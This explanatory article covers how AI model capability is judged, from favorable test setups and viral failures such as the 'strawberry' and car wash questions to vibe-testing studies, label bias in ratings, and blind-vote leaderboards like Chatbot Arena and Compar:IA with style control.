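A favorable test setup can also make a model look better, without any editing. The ARC-AGI-3 test places models in interactive puzzles without telling them the rules or the goal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it in 2026, but only with a special setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a score of 70.3 percent for the same model on the standard setup.

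An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer model therefore scored about 8 points higher on the same setup, and changing its setup added about 30 more.

Unlike with the Gemini video, the conditions here were public, and ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, verified the perfect score. The score is good evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do with suitable software around it, but poor evidence that it beats its rivals, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79 percent, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Anyone who heard only about the perfect score would probably have guessed that Astra was ahead.

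### Why models miscounted the letters in "strawberry"

In the best-known viral mistake, chatbots asked to count the r's in "strawberry" often answered two instead of three. Dreyfuss and Raux contrast this error with ChatGPT passing an operations management course from an MBA program.

The error has a lot to do with how models receive text. Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into chunks, called tokens, and replaces each with a number. A common word may be a single token, while other words become several. A tokenizer might split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers instead of the letters a person would see and count. To answer correctly, it needs to have learned from its training text that "str" contains one r and "berry" contains two, and it has to add them up.

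Writing the word out one letter at a time makes the task much easier, because each letter then usually becomes its own token. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before answering, so they can do this without a user's help.

Many people took the mistake as a sign that the models were not really intelligent, which is understandable because people give a lot of weight to failures on easy tasks. But a model can be bad at counting letters and still do well on management exams. The mistake did reveal a weakness that would matter to someone using a chatbot for crosswords or to check serial numbers.

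A correct answer about "strawberry" is now weak evidence that a model can count letters, because the question and its answer are widely posted online and have probably entered training data. Newly written questions are more informative. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for *Humanity's First Exam* and found that extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on images. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the remaining errors. This suggests that current models that reason before answering rarely make mistakes like the "strawberry" one, although the exam covers many skills besides spelling.

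People's advantage on trick questions in general has also shrunk. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 such questions, the human baseline is 83.7 percent and Claude Fable scored 81.9 percent. The statement on its website that people outperform every tested model is now crossed out. The baseline comes from only nine people, so the 1.8-point gap doesn't show that either side is better.

### The car wash question of 2026

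In early 2026, another easy question spread online. It asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, since the car has to be there. Chatbots often recommended walking, and one advised driving only if the user was already in the car, as IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think* recounts.

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, measured how often this happened. Wunderlich's company, Opper, which sells access to many models, asked 53 of them to choose between walking and driving. On a single try, 42 chose walking. Over ten more tries each, five models were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

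The single try was misleading for some models. Perplexity's Sonar was right at first, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes, but then got all ten later tries wrong. GLM-4.7 was wrong at first and then right in six tries out of ten.

Across the 530 repeated tries, 106 answers were right, or 20 percent. If every model had a 20 percent chance on each try, about 47 of the 53 should have been right at least once in ten, but only 20 were. Most models answered this question consistently, so the calculation about lucky takes doesn't apply to them. Even many takes are unlikely to produce a good clip of a model that almost never succeeds, and anyone can easily reproduce a screenshot of its failure.

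The question was also a poor guide to which model was more capable.

| Model | Right answers in ten tries |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model built for speed, was right every time, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro usually failed. GPT-5 also did better than its successor, GPT-5.2.

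People were less reliable than the jokes implied. Wunderlich had another company ask 10,000 people the same forced-choice question, and 71.5 percent chose driving, about the same rate as GPT-5. Some may have tapped a button without reading carefully, so the figure probably understates how many would choose correctly with their own car. It does show that people, at least, can get this question wrong through haste.

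Small changes in wording and setup can reverse a model's answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as an answer. For six of them, "walk" was more probable on all six versions of the car wash question. For GPT-OSS-120B, "drive" was more probable on every version, yet it answered "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten tries. The study also varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Distance shouldn't affect the answer, because the car has to be at the car wash either way, but it influenced every model. Hiding the distance shifted all seven toward "drive".

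Instructions that a user may never see can matter just as much. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the bare question right in none of 20 tries, but in 85 percent of tries when told to describe the situation and the task before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested the same instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 tries. When those instructions were part of longer prompts like the ones used in real products, it was right in 0 of 20 tries with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Chatbot apps typically add hidden instructions, so a screenshot from an app reflects those as well as the model.

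*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the failure extends beyond one question. The researchers built 1,145 problems in which numbers and details distract from a flaw that makes the plan impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, noticed the flaw and rejected the plan 54.8 percent of the time. Eight models did so less than 30 percent of the time. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers deliberately kept problems that had fooled a strong model.

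When the researchers asked about the obstacle without the distracting task, models that had just failed could often identify it, so in many cases they had the relevant knowledge. This makes the failures weaker evidence that the models lack knowledge, but they still matter to a user who needs a model to apply what it knows.

Wu and colleagues found that models with stronger general reasoning tended to avoid more traps, so results across many such problems do reflect something about capability. But someone who saw only a few examples of one kind of trap could easily misjudge which model was better overall. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 52.8 to 30.3 percent when a tool lacked a property needed for the job, and lost by 46.4 to 63.1 percent when an imitation replaced something that had to be genuine.

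### How many screenshots a rare mistake produces

Even a rare failure can go viral if enough people use the model. If a million users each ask a question that a model gets wrong 1 percent of the time, about 10,000 of them will see a mistake they could share. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, about 100 would still see one, and a single screenshot is enough to start a viral post. People therefore can't tell from the screenshot alone whether the model fails once in a hundred tries or once in ten thousand.

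Counting screenshots of a model's mistakes doesn't show how often it fails, because the count also depends on how many people use it. A model with 100 million users and a failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce 100,000 mistakes, ten times as many as a model with a million users and a failure rate of 1 percent. The more reliable model would look much worse on social media. People also tend to focus on new releases from famous companies, as they did when they shared GPT-5's errors after its launch.

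Most of the 990,000 users who got a correct answer would have no reason to post it. Social media therefore leaves out the ordinary successes, just as a company's video leaves out the failed takes, and viewers of either don't know how many attempts there were in total.

### Humanity's First Exam

A fair measure of easy mistakes has to count every attempt, as Kelly and colleagues did in *Humanity's First Exam* for the kind of question that goes viral. They identified 23 basic skills from widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which new models made elementary errors. They then wrote new questions and kept those that were simple to explain, that people could solve without expertise, and that would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. At least one of five models also had to answer each starting question incorrectly at least once in four tries.

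The exam's 544 questions form 136 families of four. In one, the model sees a picture of a neon sign and has to give the color of the third letter of each word. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that, under the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four tries, or 16 times in all. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on this measure.

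The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try and passed 92.4 percent of families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have passed only about 70 percent (0.978¹⁶), so its mistakes must have clustered in a few families. In the car wash results, too, the same models kept failing the same question. A viral failure is often good evidence that a model will fail that question again, but much weaker evidence that it will fail other easy questions.

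People also make careless mistakes on easy questions. Four people tried each starting question, and the researchers kept only the questions that at least three answered correctly. Faisal reports that these people were right 90.8 percent of the time on average, while the five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try. People's mistakes may fall on different questions than the models' do, and may seem less strange.

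Failures that several models share don't help people choose between them. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual tasks that people find intuitive. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80 percent of them failed for the same reason. A screenshot of one chatbot misreading a picture may therefore reflect the current state of AI vision more than that chatbot's ability relative to its rivals.

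Ranking models by reliability takes many questions and repeated tries, and the ranking applies only to the kind of task tested. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, but it passed 73.7 percent of the exam's families, well behind Astra.

The exam also shows how much a model's best and worst results can differ. Kelly and colleagues found that 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved between 98.5 and 100 percent of the families at least once in four tries. When the models had to be right every time, their scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent. By filming a few takes per question, a company could make an almost flawless video of the least reliable model, while a user who kept trying could get a screenshot of the most reliable one making a mistake in about ten of the 136 families.

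## Vibe-testing: how users compare models on their own tasks

Many people decide which model is better by giving both a task they need done. Enthusiasts call this vibe-testing, which means comparing models informally, with one's own prompts and judgment. Unlike someone watching a company's video, a vibe-tester sees every attempt and often knows the task well enough to spot a bad answer. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Habba and colleagues (2026) studied how people vibe-test and then tried to automate it.

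### Who vibe-tests, and what they look for

The researchers surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media sites such as X and Reddit, and 82 percent had vibe-tested a model. Of those who answered a question about benchmarks, 86 percent had encountered a model that felt much better or worse than they expected from its scores. When asked what mattered most in a response, 92 percent chose correctness, 59 percent clarity and 41 percent fit with their own work (they could choose several).

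These figures describe enthusiasts, since about 94 percent of respondents were AI experts or had another technical background, and 92 percent used AI every day. The paper describes the remaining 6 percent, or three people, as "non-technical" in its main text but "somewhat technical" in its detailed results, so the survey may not have included any ordinary users. The respondents' habits still matter because people like them write many of the reviews and threads that other people read.

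One surprising model is enough for a respondent to answer "yes", so the 86 percent figure doesn't mean that enthusiasts think benchmarks are useless. On another question, half of those who answered rated the match between their impressions and published scores at 5 or 6 out of 7. Nobody chose 1 or 7.

About three quarters of respondents tested models on tasks from their own work, and 65 percent compared different models' answers. Only 39 percent ran the same prompt more than once. Half made up their prompts as they went, and 18 percent had a "golden prompt" they always used to judge a new model quickly.

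### From a prompt to a verdict

To see how people compare models in practice, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons: 20 YouTube videos, ten Reddit threads and ten blog posts or news articles. They searched for model names alongside words such as "vs" and "feels", and kept reports that described a concrete test and gave a personal judgment of the result. They used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they had chosen by vibe-testing, to extract each test and the reviewer's criteria. The researchers then checked the extracts by hand, merged criteria with nearly the same meaning, and relabeled every test using the final list. Because they searched for subjective language, the collection can't show how common subjective judgments are.

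They concluded that users personalize a comparison twice, first by choosing what to test and then by choosing how to judge the answers. The first choice includes the kind of task, its difficulty and how vague the prompt is. The second covers correctness, clarity, tone, how tiring the answer is to read, and whether the model resists what the user is trying to do.

The paper's example is a prompt from Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5.2 vs Gemini 3.0 with 7 real-world prompts*, which Amanda Caswell wrote the day after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. She asked both chatbots to explain how language models work, including their architecture and training, to someone who knows a lot about cooking and nothing about computers. She found ChatGPT's answer intuitive and good at conveying the overall purpose, and Gemini's more methodical, with a kitchen parallel for each technical component. She chose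 ChatGPT because its explanation was conversational. A reader who wanted thorough coverage of the components could agree with her descriptions and still choose Gemini. The review doesn't mention checking either explanation for errors.

ChatGPT won five of the seven rounds. Four of the prompts were personal dilemmas, such as what to do with an inheritance, and Caswell praised ChatGPT's "wisdom" on one of them. Wisdom is a reasonable thing to want from a chatbot, but it is hard to check. The next day, Kiledjian (2025) repeated the verdict in two sentences, without the prompts, in a blog post with the same title.

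Even when a question has a right answer, correctness may not determine which model a user prefers. In Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT o3-mini vs DeepSeek R1 vs Qwen 2.5*, Caswell gave three models a puzzle about matching light switches to bulbs in another room. She praised the reasoning of all three and chose Qwen because its answer was the easiest to follow. Survey respondents who say they put correctness first may mean it and still choose by style when all the models are correct.

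Readers of such reviews can also struggle to tell what the reviewer tested. In the forum thread *I tested ChatGPT o3-mini vs DeepSeek R1 vs Qwen 2.5* (2025), which discusses that article, one reader argued that Caswell had mistakenly used DeepSeek's weaker V3 model, since her screenshots showed no reasoning. Caswell replied that she had used R1 and cropped out the reasoning. The article's conclusion also gives o3-mini's record as five wins in seven rounds, when it had won seven of nine.

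### When rewording a task changes the winner

Itzhak and colleagues next tested whether how a user words a task can change which model ranks higher. They took 100 problems from each of two programming benchmarks, invented four users (a beginner, an intermediate learner, an AI researcher and an advanced developer), and had GPT-5.1 rewrite the problems as each user might word them. One original problem asks, in a single sentence, for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one binary digit. The beginner's version also asks for simple code, short explanations and small experiments to try, while the developer's version asks for the code and a very brief note. As a control, the researchers made neutral rewrites that changed the wording but added nothing about the user.

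AI judges then compared two models' responses from each user's point of view. If only one response passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges compared the responses on seven qualities, such as clarity and fit with the user's work, and weighted these by the user's priorities.

The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model also made by OpenAI, on the first benchmark.

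| Imagined user | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | One to three words added | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 16% | 77% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 84% | 58% |

For the beginner, GPT-OSS-20B won almost every comparison on the original prompts, but GPT-5.1 won about three quarters of them after the full rewrite. The neutral rewrite made little difference, so rewording alone can't explain the reversal. Adding a word or two, such as asking for a "simple" function, shifted the result slightly toward GPT-5.1.

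Both models solved about 94 percent of the original problems, so correctness scores would have shown almost no difference between them. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose by 74 points, and only about 8 of those points came from problems that at least one of the models failed to solve.

Most of the reversal seems to come from the models' default styles. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained things at length, like a tutor. On the original prompts, the judges knew the user was a beginner but the models weren't given this information, so GPT-5.1 lost largely for leaving out explanations that nobody had requested. It usually won once the prompt included a request for them. A beginner might therefore be better off with GPT-OSS-20B when typing a bare question, but prefer GPT-5.1 when describing their situation.

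Results were similar for some other pairs. Against Gemma 3 4B, a far smaller model, Gemini 3 Pro won only 48 percent of the beginner's comparisons on the original prompts but 93 percent on the rewritten ones. But for two Qwen models closer in size, the beginner's result was 54 percent on both sets of prompts.

The rewrites may also have changed some of the tasks. The researcher's version of the binary-digit problem asks the function to return extra information along with the answer, which could fail a test that expects only true or false. Itzhak and colleagues found that 87 percent of the problems solved with the original prompt were still solved after rewriting. They inspected 20 of the remaining problems by hand and judged that rewriting had not changed the task.

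### AI judges in place of users

No beginners or developers took part in these comparisons, so the choice of judges matters. GPT-5.1 wrote the rewritten prompts and was one of the three judges of its own answers. When the researchers excluded judges that were also competing, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner still rose from 7 to 72 percent after rewriting. For the advanced developer it fell from 88 to 40 percent, so excluding those judges turned GPT-5.1's narrow win on the rewritten prompts into a loss. In another check, Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge. GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner then rose from 4 to only 40 percent, so GPT-OSS-20B stayed ahead. The direction of the shift looks reliable, but whether it changes the winner depends partly on which models write the prompts and judge the answers.

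The researchers also asked six graduate students to judge 32 comparisons without seeing the models' names. On the original prompts, the students agreed with the AI judges 89 percent of the time. On the rewritten prompts, they agreed with them only 50 percent of the time and with one another 40 percent. Only eight comparisons used rewritten prompts, and the students found the long answers exhausting to read. None of the 32 comparisons involved GPT-OSS-20B. The human evidence therefore supports the AI judges' verdicts on the original prompts, but not yet the finding that personalizing the prompts reverses those verdicts.

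### What a handful of prompts can show

The best argument for vibe-testing is that it can catch problems that benchmarks don't score, like those that led the maintainers in METR's study to reject code that had passed its tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that something was slightly off about a GPT-4o update before the company released it and then had to withdraw it. Vibe-testing also lets people try the tasks that matter most to them, which no public benchmark is likely to include.

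But most vibe-tests are very small. The two models in the earlier example are right 90 and 80 percent of the time. The table shows what a user would find after giving both the same prompts and counting the right answers.

| Number of prompts | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| 7 | 55% | 27% | 17% |
| 30 | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 97% | 1% | 2% |

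When a user tries three prompts on both models, the better one comes out ahead only 38 percent of the time, even though the worse one makes twice as many mistakes. A tie is the most likely result, and the user will then probably choose by style.

Chance can also decide a short test when the reviewer judges by preference instead of correctness. If a reviewer liked two models equally and picked each winner at random, one or the other would win all three rounds of a three-prompt test 25 percent of the time. In a seven-prompt test, one or the other would win at least five rounds 45 percent of the time. ChatGPT's 5–2 victory is therefore weak evidence that Caswell would prefer it on another seven prompts. She also doesn't mention running any prompt more than once, so readers can't tell whether an answer was typical or lucky. Such reviews remain common, and the 2026 articles listed in Caswell's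 *AI Face-Off* include comparisons with seven and 15 prompts.

A careful reader learns more from a full answer than whether it is right, and a large difference between models may show quickly. Someone who uses two models every day for a month also has far more than three prompts to judge by. Vibe-testing works best for finding out which model suits one person's regular work, provided that person repeats the prompts and checks the answers. It is much weaker evidence of which model is more capable in general.

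### How a model's name changes its ratings

Vibe-testers usually know which model they are using, and its reputation can affect their verdict. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald et al., 2026) tested this by misleading some participants about their model. Each of 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to produce an image, a job application message and some humorous acronyms. Beforehand, they saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. For a third of participants, the page accurately described the model they would use. For another third it described a better model, and for the rest a worse one.

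Before using the model, people who had seen the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had seen the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after the three tasks but did not close. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. Participants' performance also did not predict how their opinion of the model changed. Their opinion rose if the model had exceeded their expectations or if they had become more confident in working with it.

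The description also changed how people used the model. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more messages, which were shorter and more like commands. Those who expected a weak one wrote longer messages and worked with it more collaboratively. A model's reputation can therefore affect both the prompts and the judgment in a vibe-test.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a model's name, because the page also gave scores. Each person used only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a famous name would reverse a direct comparison. GPT-5 graded the participants' work, and its grades correlated only weakly with human raters' grades (about 0.3), although the human raters agreed with one another no better. The finding about first impressions doesn't depend on those grades, so it is more reliable.

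Studies of a simpler label, whether a person or an AI wrote a text, have had mixed results. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people choosing between stories picked the AI-written one 47.8 percent of the time when the labels were correct and 61.5 percent when the researchers swapped them. But in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants preferred AI-written relationship advice whichever label it carried. About 31 percent of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task, so many may have barely noticed the label.

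Using AI judges doesn't reliably remove the effect of names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that AI judges scored a text higher when it was labeled "Claude" and lower when it was labeled "Gemini", whichever model had written it. False labels shifted preferences by up to 50 percentage points. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cautions that real names make it hard to tell a judge's preference for itself from the effect of a model's reputation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to medical questions. Revealing the models' names reduced the judges' preference for their own model's answers by about a tenth of a place in the ranking.

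A user can avoid much of this by asking someone else to hide the models' names, as public voting sites do, before comparing the answers. The style may still reveal which model wrote an answer.

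## Chatbot Arena and Compar:IA: ranking models by blind public votes

The best-known site for blind public votes is Chatbot Arena, which university researchers opened in April 2023. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A company called Arena now runs the site, and its November 22 leaderboard covers 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). The French government opened a similar site, Compar:IA, in October 2024.

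### One vote, step by step

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt on any subject, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can keep talking to both before choosing one of the two answers, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The next vote is between two new models. Some models are unreleased ones that companies test under codenames, according to Arena's FAQ. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes the same basic steps, so the method has changed little since 2023.

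Chatbot Arena pairs some models more often than others. Its original design favored pairs for which one more vote would reduce uncertainty the most. In a simulation by Chiang and colleagues, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the models' win rates to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800.

Visitors can also chat with models they pick by name, but Arena leaves votes from these chats out of the ranking because the models aren't anonymous. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes three other filters. One removes conversations in which the visitor tries to find out a model's identity, for example by asking its name. Another limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10 percent of votes. Since September 2025, a third filter has removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

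Careless voters are hard to catch. Chiang and colleagues tested an early detection method on 25 ordinary users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed 100 times. At a strict setting, the method caught 13 of the careless users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. A looser setting caught 21 but wrongly flagged eight ordinary users.

Since March 2026, Arena has also turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into blind comparisons. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left, and also favored models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers. It now estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

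### From votes to scores

To turn votes into scores, Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each model. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64 percent, for a gap of 100 points, and 50.3 percent for a gap of 2 points.

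| Gap in points | Higher model's expected share of wins | Direct votes needed to confirm the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 120,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 10,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 50 |
| 200 | 76.0% | about 10 |

The last column gives the number of direct votes between the two models needed for the lead to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The site can reach that threshold with fewer direct votes because votes comparing either model with others also help determine the scores. But a 2-point lead is too small for someone using both models to notice, however many votes the site collects.

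The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that nobody has compared directly. If A beats B 64 percent of the time and B beats C 64 percent of the time, A is 200 points above C and should beat it 76 percent of the time.

Only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,500 doesn't mean that a model is good. If every model answered a certain kind of question poorly, visitors could vote "both are bad" every time without lowering the scores as a whole.

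### How close the top models are

On November 22, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. According to the formula, voters would prefer Carbon to Argon 51 percent of the time. Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder both had 1,512, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. The model in 15th place had 1,493, and voters would prefer Carbon to it only 55 percent of the time.

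The gap between first and second place is often smaller than this. An earlier Arena leaderboard, from around September, listed Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,505. A one-point lead gives the higher-ranked model an expected win share of 50.1 percent, so someone who heard that Fable 5 was "the top model" would have learned almost nothing about how it compared with Opus 4.6.

The November leaderboard also had Opus 4.6, which joined in February, one point above the much newer Claude Fable 5.2. The two may still differ in capability, because when both models answer a visitor's question well, the vote depends on taste, much as differences in scores on a saturated benchmark depend on chance. No OpenAI model was in the top 15, although GPT-6 Astra had been on the leaderboard since September.

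Rankings are much less certain where votes are scarce. LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) ranked a Baidu model first on its French-language leaderboard of December 21, 2025, with 1,503 points based on 179 votes. The margin of error was plus or minus 47 points, and the model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 38th.

### How well voters agree with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the public's votes against those of experts, who were graduate students at UC Berkeley. The researchers sampled 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, and did the same for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts didn't know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison.

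Voters agreed with individual experts 73 to 83 percent of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79 or 90 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the public's votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between the two rates to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These agreement figures are inflated because every judge usually preferred GPT-4 Turbo. If voters choose it 81 percent of the time and an expert chooses it 89 percent, they will often agree even if their reasons are unrelated. The table compares the agreement Chiang and colleagues observed with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

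| Judges | Llama-2-13B: observed | By chance | GPT-3.5 Turbo: observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% | 79.4% | 75.6% |

The chance figures assume that every judgment picked a winner, so ties would change them somewhat. Still, a single vote seems to have been a fairly weak guide to how a careful expert would judge the same two answers.

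The totals are more reassuring, because the public and the experts favored the same model. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81 percent of comparisons with Llama-2-13B and 76 percent of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while experts preferred it in 83 to 89 percent. The public understated the gap, as would happen if some people voted at random. If careful voters preferred one model 85 percent of the time and a quarter of all voters chose at random, the overall share would fall to about 76 percent.

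Random voting mistakes shrink the gaps between models without changing their order. Mistakes that consistently favor one kind of answer are more serious, because extra votes don't cancel them. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models judge deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

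Voters' mistakes also limit how much a model gains from being right. If voters pick the right answer 74 percent of the time, as Jung and colleagues found for mathematical questions, a model that was always right would score only about 180 points higher than one that was always wrong.

### How well public votes match benchmarks

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, compared Compar:IA's ranking with seven benchmarks that don't use public votes. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

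| Benchmark | What it covers | Models compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions | 32 | 0.75 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks combined | 38 | 0.72 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 13 | 0.70 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract visual puzzles | 10 | 0.54 |
| LiveBench | Mixed, regularly updated tasks | 17 | 0.42 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.41 |
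| Aider Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 10 | 0.38 |

With a correlation of 0.72, two models picked at random would be in the same order on both lists roughly three times in four. This is good evidence that blind votes reflect capability to a considerable extent. The lower correlations are each based on 10 to 17 models, so they are too uncertain to show that voters are worse at judging code than science.

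These correlations cover a wide range of models, and telling a strong model from a weak one is easier than ranking the best few. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 154.9 on the Epoch index, far above the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash at 140.3. But on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 5th and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15th.

Compar:IA's ranking also had a correlation of 0.79 with Chatbot Arena's across 49 models, so two groups of voters who mostly wrote in different languages reached similar verdicts. Both groups could share tastes in style, though, so this agreement is weaker evidence about capability than agreement with a benchmark.

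### Adjusting scores for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, examined why the small, cheap GPT-4o mini ranked surprisingly high while Claude models ranked lower than users' experience suggested. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) reports that the rankings changed after the group adjusted for answer length and formatting.

The adjustment, called style control, adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula. For each vote, the program measures how much longer one answer was than the other and how many more headings, lists and bold phrases it had. It then estimates how strongly each difference is associated with winning. A model's adjusted score estimates how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

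For example, suppose voters prefer A to B in 60 percent of comparisons, and A uses much more bold text. A's odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If that much extra bold text is associated with 20 percent higher odds across all votes, the program divides 1.5 by 1.2 and gets 1.25. A's adjusted share of wins is then 1.25/2.25, or about 56 percent.

Style control can adjust for any feature that a program can measure. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended it to an answer's emotional tone. They caution that a positive tone may correlate with real quality, in which case the adjustment would also remove some of quality's effect on the rankings. Arena left style control off its leaderboard for web-search models in August 2025, after noticing that style had different effects there.

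### What wins a vote on Compar:IA

Compar:IA works much like Chatbot Arena. It describes its ranking as a measure of human preference, not of accuracy or technical capability. Zilinskas, who works for the site, and two university colleagues analyzed 137,293 French-language votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. About 11 percent of conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text visible when the person voted.

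The first analysis covered formatting alone. An answer with more bold text than its rival by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between answers) had 19 percent higher odds of winning, so it would win 54.3 percent of otherwise even contests. Headings were linked to 9 percent higher odds, lists to 7 percent and emoji to 3.5 percent. Code blocks made no clear difference.

Longer answers usually have more bold text, so the researchers added length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure to the model. Bold text was then linked to 11 percent higher odds, and length to 8 percent. Varied vocabulary had the strongest positive link, at 17 percent, which may partly reflect specialized terms that suit the topic.

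On the scale that both sites use, 19 percent higher odds correspond to 30 points, and 11 percent higher odds to 18. Only 34 points separated the first and 15th models on Chatbot Arena in November. If bold text mattered as much there, formatting differences could decide the order of the top models.

The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-OSS-120B, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. Where many models have nearly the same score, a change of a few points can move a model many places.

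Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. When people voted after a single exchange, extra bold text was linked to 30 percent higher odds of winning, compared with 7 percent when they had asked at least one more question. This may be because people who keep talking get better evidence about a model and rely less on appearance. But they may also choose to continue mainly for certain tasks, so the comparison doesn't prove that longer conversations cause the difference.

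### Why a longer answer may be a better one

Style control may remove more than bias, because length and formatting can be part of what makes an answer good. A recipe with quantities and cooking times is longer than one without them, and numbered steps make it easier to follow. If more capable models tend to give more complete answers, adjusting for length penalizes them for that completeness.

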